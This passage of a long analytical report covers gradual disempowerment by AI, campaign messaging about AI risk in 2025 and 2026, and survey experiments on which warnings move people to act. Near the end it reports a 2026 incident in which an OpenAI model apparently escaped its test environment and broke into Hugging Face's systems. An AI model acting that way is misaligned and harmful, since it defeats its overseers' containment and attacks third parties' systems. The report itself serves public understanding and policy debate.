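|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Published in national accounts | A lasting fall well below its long-run level, about 60% in the US |
| AI's share of GDP | National accounts include AI's earnings in company profits | AI's share grows mainly at labour's expense |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Business surveys ask about AI use, which does not show who decides | Managers can no longer explain or reverse the decisions |
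| AI spending without supervision | Banks and payment companies hold transaction records | It grows faster than household spending for several years |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Official statistics on profits and pay by industry | Most investment goes to industries that employ hardly anyone |
| Human share of widely consumed content | Platforms count views but cannot always identify AI content | Most of what people read and watch comes from AI |
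| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys and studies of conversations | Many people consult only AI about important decisions |
| Complexity of legislation | Length and cross-references in published laws | Legislators cannot tell what a bill does without AI |
| AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Some governments publish inventories, often without security systems | An institution could not operate if its AI failed |
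| Effect of democratic processes on outcomes | Academic comparisons of public opinion with policy | Policy stops changing when opinion or the government does |

Some obvious indicators would be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so a legislator who watched only wages would see good news for years. Labour's share of GDP is a better guide, though it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

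The comparison with rentier states suggests also tracking the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. Income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries, and finance ministries already publish the figures. A steady shift toward taxes on AI profits would show that a state was becoming less dependent on its workers, even if every household was better off.

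To measure AI's influence on culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking widely consumed content. For music, that makes listening more relevant than the number of tracks produced. The music service Deezer reported in 2025 that AI-generated tracks made up more than a quarter of those it received each day but only about 0.5% of listening. The researchers also propose testing whether new models can influence people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies, since most existing tests concentrate on science and mathematics.

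*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured a small part of the problem by tracking signs of disempowerment in conversations with AI that users had rated. By November 2025, users showed signs of moderate vulnerability in about 4% of these conversations. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs became markedly more common from June 2025. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the mix of users may have changed. The study also cannot show whether humans are losing control of institutions, but it does show that a company could monitor such a trend month by month.

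Repeated measurement is important because influence can grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser. Its index of disempowerment is what the person could have achieved with no adviser, minus what they can expect to achieve with one. Suppose someone could score 100 alone and 110 with a new adviser. The index would be −10, which means the advice helps. If they could expect only 80 after some years of growing reliance, the index would be 20, and a single test at launch would have missed the change. The index also judges both outcomes by the person's original goals, so an adviser cannot lower the index by changing what the person wants.

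Institutions are harder to model than one person and one adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect a gradual loss of control until they have already given up their authority. It concludes that even for military systems alone, researchers need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. They also need a way to distinguish AI that helps a person decide from AI that decides for them, a problem Kulveit and colleagues list among their open questions. For example, a caseworker who approves every recommendation might be deciding carefully or might have stopped reading, and the agency's statistics would look the same either way.

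Kulveit and colleagues would also look for effects that pass from one system to another, for example by tracking how far AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation. They suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI's right to own assets, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because anyone who evades a rule that reduces profit gains an advantage, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a favourable commentary on the paper, identifies no good solution. Campaigners could at least ask legislators to order the measurements, since legislators can do that without first agreeing how serious the danger is.

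### What climate campaigners had

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. Climate change is the best-known slow harm to have prompted official warnings. Charles David Keeling began regular measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. It is now above 420. Campaigners can show people a graph of these measurements, which sceptics can check against data from other stations.

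Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its scientists review published research, and government delegates approve the main summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to dismiss the findings later. A climate treaty followed in 1992. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They agreed on that goal 57 years after Keeling started measuring, so not knowing the right warning level for AI is a poor reason to put off collecting data.

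The warnings about climate change were much more effective than the response to them. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. By the time governments understood the problem, their economies depended on coal, oil and gas, much as the benefits agency would depend on its software.

Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer. Chin dates the scientific warning about the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners to 1974, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase them out, to 1987. But only a few companies made these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators. Campaigners also had something to show after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable image, and no substitute would give an employer all the savings of AI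 while keeping people in charge.

AI has the beginnings of a scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, and the UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a panel of 40 experts. But such panels mainly assess research that others have done, and human influence is harder to measure than carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so measurements from a few stations can represent the planet, and physics connects its concentration to warming. Human influence has no natural unit, and much of the evidence about it is in the records of companies and agencies that may not want to share them.

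### Whether voters, markets or better AI would correct the drift

Elections restrain a government because politicians who ignore voters' aims can lose office, so voters who noticed what was happening might elect someone to stop it. In the benefits agency, voters could remove the minister, but the new one would inherit the same software and the same shortage of trained staff. Democracies have introduced minimum wages and broken up monopolies against the owners' wishes, so *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is too pessimistic when it argues that they are built to leave private economic power alone and that elections will not restrain AI companies either. But democracies did these things while owners needed workers and governments needed soldiers, so their record does not show what votes could achieve without that leverage.

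Markets might protect people who own shares, land or other property. Matthew Barnett commented online on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues the day it was posted. He pointed out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off. People could likewise trade with AI systems and grow richer as their relative power declined. He added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, in which case a loss of human power need not be bad overall.

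The paper uses the English aristocracy to make the opposite point, citing Beren Millidge's argument that landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital at the start of a transformation guarantees little. Both accounts of the aristocracy may be accurate, but a comfortable decline requires a state that keeps enforcing the property rights of people it no longer needs. Someone who loses their savings today can usually find a job, but a person with only investments to live on would have nothing to fall back on.

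A more practical objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that researchers should leave most of the work until later. The post argues that a takeover or a coup could come too quickly for anyone to respond, whereas a gradual process would give people time to learn about the problem as it developed and to use powerful AI to solve it. It adds that AI which reliably shared our aims could increase our effective control, so refusing to hand decisions to it might be a serious mistake.

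Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AI is the main reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough, because people often see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Waiting is still reasonable for research that will be much easier in a few years. The case for waiting is weaker for measurement, since nobody can go back and record how many decisions people made in 2026, and for preserving staff skills that an agency is about to lose.

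### The missing conflicts

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a more basic objection, that people in these scenarios hardly resist. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out social processes that might slow or reverse it. People interpret a new technology and organise against it, and their opponents organise in turn. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects that highly skilled workers who lose their jobs to AI may be even better placed to organise.

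He also doubts that the process would be uniform. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global and permanent", but the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. Some countries might therefore adopt AI slowly or reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back could lose ground to others, and they admit that their remedies depend on international coordination. Their answer is weaker where there is less competitive pressure, and that pressure would differ between a car factory and a benefits agency.

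Jedlička's criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, cultural resistance and unrest mostly as things that AI will overcome. But the example of the Luddites weakens his argument. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. Workers gained much more over the following century through unions and the vote, when factories could not run without them. If AI can replace them, even widespread resistance might fail.

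Jedlička's own proposal is a "social singularity", the point at which people expect very powerful AI strongly enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it, possibly before it exists. A warning could then prevent what it predicts, and campaigners would have more influence on the outcome than they do in the gradual scenarios. He suggests that growing public concern about AI's unpredictable dangers could bring about the social singularity, but he thinks its timing and character are hard to predict. He concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere.

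## From extinction to replacement: how campaign wording changed in 2025 and 2026

When Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, AI safety campaigners had spent almost two years warning mainly about sudden catastrophe. Over the next two years, some of them began to lead instead with the complaint that companies were building AI to replace people, though their demands of governments changed much less.

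### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 and collected almost 65,000 signatures that month. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In an introductory paragraph, the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It then lists concerns about the technology, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally extinction.

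The 2023 extinction statement had mentioned only the last of these. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety describes the new statement as building on that one. Both were meant to create common knowledge of how many people were worried, but the organisers of the new statement also attached a demand.

The order of the list is weak evidence of a change of mind. The institute wrote that concerns range from obsolescence to "even potential human extinction", so extinction may come last because it is the worst. The institute also did not call the disempowerment gradual. It attributed every item to superintelligence, which might disempower people in a week. The list is also in the introduction, not in the sentence that people signed.

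The signatories had different reasons for signing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is a copy of the launch announcement that the institute's website dates to the following March. It quotes several signatories. Stuart Russell cited extinction, the Duke of Sussex wanted AI to serve humanity, "not replace it", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising.

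### "Designed to replace humans"

The Future of Life Institute has published two versions of a web page that asks visitors to act. Neither is dated, but the older one, *Stand with humanity*, recommends an article from March 2025. That version opens with the race to build superhuman AI and warns that "uncontrolled AI could soon disempower humanity". The newer one, *Protect what's human*, opens by accusing Big Tech of building uncontrollable systems "designed to replace humans".

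Much of the rest is the same. On both pages, the institute says that companies want to replace humankind and that their real customers are employers. Both contain the same list of dangers, from bioweapons to extinction, and the same demand: "We must stop the development of superhuman AI." The institute moved an argument it was already making to the top of the page and put more of the blame on Big Tech. It also dropped the word "disempower", though on the older page the word seems to have meant a takeover by uncontrolled AI rather than a slow loss of influence.

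In February 2026 the institute took the new message to voters. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the Protect What's Human campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its advertisements are about work and childhood. Combs describes two 60-second films in *Protect what's human*. In one, a narrator asks whether young Americans will have the teachers, coaches and first dates that their parents had, and whether they will "be able to think for themselves". In the other, a narrator praises the hands that built America and says that they "must build what comes next". The closing text asks viewers to regulate AI but names no bill. The narrators don't mention superintelligence or extinction in the passages that Combs and Hardin quote.

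The question about thinking for oneself is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about culture. Megan Garcia, the campaign's most prominent supporter, has a different kind of complaint. She sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her case has a victim and a company that a court could hold responsible, so a legislator would know how to respond, but it does not show that people in general are losing influence.

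### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A month later the institute and a coalition of unions, faith groups and conservative and progressive organisations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that they drafted its 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans.

The coalition objects to a "race to replace". It says AI first replaces people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles, which concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The declaration keeps the October ban on superintelligence almost word for word as one of its 33 principles, but never mentions extinction, although the coalition accuses "an influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity.

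Some of the declaration's other principles would apply to the benefits agency. One is that people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, which the agency's managers did. Another is that people should have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems. After six years the managers would still have the authority, but hardly any staff would have the capacity, so the agency would be violating the declaration while complying with every state law on frontier AI. The coalition does not say how to measure capacity or who should check it.

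The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, endorsed only the spirit of the principles and added its own demands for stronger collective bargaining and for governments to set an example in how they buy AI. A purchasing rule could require the benefits agency to keep enough trained caseworkers, which a ban on superintelligence would not do.

### Campaigners who still lead with extinction

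ControlAI has barely changed its message. Its home page, *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, repeats the 2023 comparison with nuclear war and proposes one remedy, a ban on superintelligence. On a page about its American work, ControlAI says it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk aside, such as moratoriums on data centres. It would presumably say the same about a limit on automated benefit decisions. It wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including China and non-state groups, so it does not single out the big technology companies.

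PauseAI warns of both extinction and replacement. In its *FAQ*, the group cites an average estimate from AI researchers of a 14% chance of very bad outcomes such as extinction, and compares AI to a plane whose engineers give the same chance of a crash. PauseAI blames "market dynamics" for a race in which companies sacrifice safety to stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues also blame competition, but for the spread of AI through workplaces and governments, which the FAQ does not discuss. For the 2026 campaign that leads with jobs, PauseAI planned coalitions with unions, parents' associations and health workers.

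By the autumn of 2026, groups that had little to do with AI safety were using the language of extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page for a protest on 20 October, lists National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. The page then quotes AI company staff and politicians, starting with an Anthropic researcher who says that AI could kill all humans. The organisers mention jobs, the climate and surveillance further down.

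### AI Now and the fight about power

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, rejects talk of extinction as a way to organise people. In a 2025 report, it called AI "a fight about power, not progress". It argued that the best-known warnings, about existential risk or technical bias, are often disconnected from people's material lives, and told campaigners to show how the industry works against ordinary people's interests.

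AI Now suggested starting with three subjects. The first was DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whose staff planned to use AI to assess emails in which federal employees justified their jobs. AI Now argued that efficiency was a pretext for dismantling public services and centralising power. The second was data centres, which raise energy costs and draw on local water supplies. AI Now pointed to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism had led to pauses in construction. The third was companies that use personal data to set individual prices and wages.

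In AI Now's account, technology executives and their political allies take power from everyone else. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone taking power in this way. It could also come from AI that works well, whereas AI Now says that DOGE's tools were not good enough for the job.

### Ten campaign texts compared

The table covers the main texts. The harm a text mentions first is not always the one its writers consider most important, as the October statement shows.

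| Text | Date | Harm named first | Slow loss of influence | Blamed | Request to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, report chapter | 2025 | Concentration of power in the AI industry | Yes, for citizens, workers and consumers | AI companies and their political allies | Organise workers and local communities |
| Future of Life Institute, older action page | Undated, probably 2025 | Uncontrolled AI disempowering humanity | Disempowerment, but apparently sudden | AI companies, and policymakers who give in to them | Spread the word and help stop superhuman AI |
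| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Economic obsolescence and disempowerment | Named, but not described as slow | Leading AI companies | Sign a call for a ban |
| Future of Life Institute, newer action page | Undated | Replacement of people by AI | Partly, through lost jobs and control | Big Tech, and policymakers who give in to it | Spread the word and help stop superhuman AI |
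| Hardin and Combs, Protect What's Human advertisements | February 2026 | Replacement at work and in childhood | Hinted at | Silicon Valley, in the launch announcement | Support regulation |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026 | Replacement in creative and caring roles, then in most jobs | Yes | AI companies and a "fringe" | Endorse the principles |
| ControlAI, home page | Undated | Extinction | No | Anyone who builds superintelligence | Support a ban |
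| PauseAI, FAQ | Undated | Extinction | No | Competition between AI companies | Volunteer, protest or write letters |
| PauseAI, jobs campaign | 2026 | Job loss | Yes | AI companies | Share a story and write to a politician |
| Irreplaceable, walkout page | October 2026 | Extinction | Partly, in a demand that the public decide AI's future | Technology executives | Walk out and sign a demand for a freeze |

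### Naming a slow harm, explaining it and showing it

A campaign can name a slow harm in one word, but it needs an argument to explain how the harm would happen and data to show that it has begun. The Future of Life Institute named disempowerment in October 2025, and the coalition behind the declaration described it at more length. ControlAI's home page and PauseAI's FAQ don't mention it.

Few of the campaigners explain disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues do, by arguing that institutions will need people less and less. The declaration gives the order in which people lose their roles, but it doesn't explain why an institution that could do without them would stop listening to them. PauseAI comes closer in its jobs campaign, which asks about workers losing their say but leaves the question open. The Future of Life Institute's action page explains why employers would buy AI that does a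 job faster and more cheaply, but this is only the start of the economic argument. AI Now has the fullest explanation, though of a different process, in which companies gain power by controlling information and infrastructure and by backing friendly politicians.

Evidence is scarcer still. None of the ten texts tracks a measure of human influence over time, such as the share of benefit claims that people decide. The institute's action page has a graph of what AI can do, but not of what people have stopped doing. When the institute launched its advertisements, its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI was already erasing jobs, but the announcement contains no figure. PauseAI asks readers to send in their own stories. AI Now cites news reports and research for its examples, so readers can check them. These examples show that officials and companies have used AI against workers and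 customers, which is evidence of a struggle over power in particular places.

### Conviction or better-polling words

At least some of the campaigners take the slow danger seriously. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has since founded a campaign group called Evitable. In an appeal to donors, Evitable warns that most current safety work is unlikely to be enough if catastrophe comes through gradual disempowerment. It probably did not include this warning to raise money, since donors who already fear superintelligence would have given without hearing about a second danger. Krueger still worries about extinction, and in January 2026 he wrote an essay titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. The Future of Life Institute's interest in replacement goes back to at least March 2023, when it asked about jobs and obsolescence in its pause letter.

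Campaigners may equally have chosen words that poll well for a demand they already had. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues advised them to talk about familiar harms such as threats to jobs and children. Three months later, the institute's advertisements were about jobs and children. The institute also publicised how popular the declaration's principles were. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the declaration's website lists 69% support for banning superintelligence until it is proven safe. Evitable planned polls, focus groups and trials of rival wordings. But the October statement came out before their advice was published, and a poll of principles that a coalition has already drafted cannot explain why it drafted them.

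The institute's stated reason is that it wants to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley and reach people who already feel AI's effects. That meant finding allies, and Ben Cumming, its head of communications, boasted that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which quotes him, notes that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Wording about replacement lets them sign without sharing those fears.

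PauseAI's organisers openly say that what attracts people differs from what the group is for. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. He and his colleagues still bring conversations with politicians back to extinction. A reader replied that PauseAI in Britain behaves quite differently. Fournes, who leads PauseAI, treats even the pause as partly a means to an end. He says a movement needs one simple demand, and that its "real product" is a large group of people who understand catastrophic risk.

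Humans in Control, founded in January 2026 to organise volunteers before the next presidential election, tells the public that AI should help people, not replace them. Its long-term aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The group lists both openly among its principles.

Online video has led some campaigners to use more dramatic wording instead. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. A campaigner who only wanted attention might not choose to warn about a slow danger.

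Campaigners' demands are better evidence of what they believe than their wording is. The superintelligence ban would apply to AI that far surpasses everyone at almost everything, but software could take over the benefits agency if it decided claims about as well as an ordinary caseworker and cost less. Campaigners could reply that more capable AI would speed up every such handover, so a ban would give people more time. Even so, someone worried mainly about gradual disempowerment would also want rules for the agency, and the institute asks for none in its advertisements or on its action page. The declaration does call for people to keep the ability to overrule AI, which makes it the best evidence that concern about gradual disempowerment has changed what campaigners want. But the institute wrote it with unions and churches, which had their own reasons to defend human work long before there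 were any statements about superintelligence.

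## Experiments on which AI warnings make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues advised talking about familiar harms, based partly on a test in which messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. Other researchers have tested AI warnings, but their results are harder to turn into advice, partly because the studies measured different things.

A warning may make people worry more, favour a law, say they would sign a petition, or actually sign one. Of these effects, a legislator who waits for complaints notices only the signature. Most of the experiments measure no more than worry or opinion, which a survey can record in a few minutes.

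### Eighteen messages ranked by Americans

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI to build support for regulating it. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they and their co-authors surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages about AI would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

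Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Inequality and mental health also did poorly, but mental health scored low mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can lower a theme's rank.

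This kind of forced choice produces only a ranking. Someone who would never sign a petition about AI still has to pick a winner from each set of four, so jobs could beat extinction by a wide margin even if neither got anyone to act. This possibility is worth taking seriously because participants in the foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

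### Environmental harm in a British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its preregistered randomised trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores compare the harms with one another and are not percentages of people.

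By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is better evidence of action than choosing between messages, but the figure covers all participants, so it does not show which harm produced the signatures. Differences between harms would also have been hard to detect. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab had planned to divide its participants into eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, the signing rates of two groups would have had to differ by around eight percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

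In both the British and American rankings, warnings about jobs move people more than warnings about extinction. The Seismic Foundation had no messages about the environment, so the rankings do not conflict on that topic. They do not necessarily conflict over children either, since the British category of relationships also covered adults' relationships. Participants often mentioned child safety in their own comments during the week when the news was full of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, producing fake nude images. A trial in a different week might have produced a somewhat different ranking of harms.

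Environmental harm probably does well because people can do something about it. A data centre stands in a particular place, it uses water and electricity that residents pay for, and a local authority can refuse it permission. It therefore meets nearly all the requirements of an alarm. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, protesters at a march in London in February 2026 frequently mentioned data centres and water, even though the organisers had brought them together to talk about AI in general.

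The AI risk that frightens people most apparently differs from the one that most moves them to act. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab's research found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But a person can be horrified by a weapon that chooses its own targets and have no idea whom to write to about it. A comparison of two other studies hints at the same gap between fear and action, though their samples and questions differed. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%), but in the British trial, warnings about jobs did considerably more than warnings about relationships to make people willing to act.

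Both organisations have an interest in the subject. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public, and its test supported advice it already had reasons to give. Social Change Lab's founder worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the proposal on Manifund lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, so a sceptic may not be surprised that environmental harm came first. Registering a trial in advance and assigning people at random reduce this kind of bias but do not remove it, because the researchers still choose what participants read. A vivid text about a village's water would do better than a dry one about extinction, whatever people thought of the two dangers.

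The trial is also limited to Britain. Social Change Lab had hoped to run it in the United States too, where workers have less legal protection and might react more strongly to a warning about jobs.

### From willingness to sign to signatures

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the study, a research foundation in Berlin pays Battiston's salary, and no campaign group backed the work.

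The researchers randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The third said the future was uncertain and promised to do some of both. Those given a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

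| Statement | People who want politicians to intervene | People willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement thus made people want more from their government without making them noticeably more willing to ask for it. Little in it may have been new to them, since about two thirds already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but this is too gloomy about warnings, because both falls followed statements that contained good news.

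The results were more discouraging when people had the chance to act on their answers. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The survey's setup was partly responsible. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it appeared on the last screen, and people had to leave for another website. An easier way of signing may partly explain the much higher proportion in the British trial. Still, signing a petition or writing to a legislator always takes some effort, and campaigners should expect that most people who say they would do it will not.

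Change.org did not reveal which statement each signatory had read, so the experiment could not show whether the pessimistic statement led more people to sign. The balanced petition, which promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, collected 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

People who wanted politicians to intervene also did not necessarily agree on a remedy. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in what they wanted from government. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which could have masked a small effect. But the effect of a single statement seems to fade quickly, and nearly all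 the experiments on AI warnings use a single message or a single sitting. They cannot show how people respond to hearing the same warning from several sources for a year, which is what a campaign aims for.

The results were similar in all three countries despite their different labour laws and welfare systems. This gives some reason to think that findings from one country apply to others, but none of the three was Britain, and none of the statements was about the environment or extinction.

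### Nearer dates, fear and hope

Campaigners often stress how soon advanced AI might arrive, presumably because a danger two years away should alarm people more than one decades away. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told three groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment. A nearer date did not increase it further, and none of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

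UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that when the researchers examined the dates separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that this forecast was more believable. The result does not establish that a distant date works better than a near one, because a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another may differ by chance. But it does weaken the assumption that people will ignore a danger unless it is imminent, which would count against any warning about gradual disempowerment. In 2024 a forecast of mass automation within two years may have sounded far-fetched, and it might sound less so now.

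A master's student at Oxford compared fearful and hopeful articles about AI in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk, supported the experiment. She wrote three articles, all saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One focused on the danger, one focused on promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

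The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high (7 on a seven-point scale), compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation by similar amounts, with a slightly larger but not significantly different increase from the hopeful one. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. The frightening and hopeful articles each made people a little more likely to say they would read about the subject or start a conversation about it within six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

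The student has said that she measured too many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could also explain the results. But if belief in a remedy does drive support for regulation, campaigners who warn about gradual disempowerment have a problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, and a campaigner who repeated this might frighten people and lose their support for the limits.

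Two studies from 2026 confirm that a single session can change what people think. Hou, Hao and colleagues analysed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions before and after reading about AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The 97 who read articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms changed their views substantially. The others read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described AI in human terms and some of which avoided doing so. The wording made little or no difference.

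Hou and colleagues found that readers' views of AI did not noticeably change when a text said that companies use algorithms to decide what people see, rather than that the algorithms decide. This may be useful to campaigners against gradual disempowerment, whose warning does not involve a scheming AI. But Hou and colleagues tested the two styles only in neutral texts, so the result could be different for a warning.

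The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, there was no comparison group, and the organisers asked for the second estimate as soon as the event was over. Neither study measured whether participants took any action afterwards.

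### Victims, incidents and metaphors

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories told through statistics. Participants found the individual cases more vivid, and this accounted for the difference. Psychologists had found the same pattern in charitable giving, where an appeal about one named child tends to raise more money than one that gives a figure for thousands.

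The benefits agency would be a poor subject for such a story because its handover to software injures nobody for years. A campaigner could describe a claimant whom the software wrongly denied benefits, but that story is about an error and would be just as moving if a caseworker had made it.

A real incident may partly substitute for a victim in a warning. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups held by the research firm Engagious used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script argued for taking catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped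 its test environment that summer and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They now found plausible what had sounded like speculation in July.

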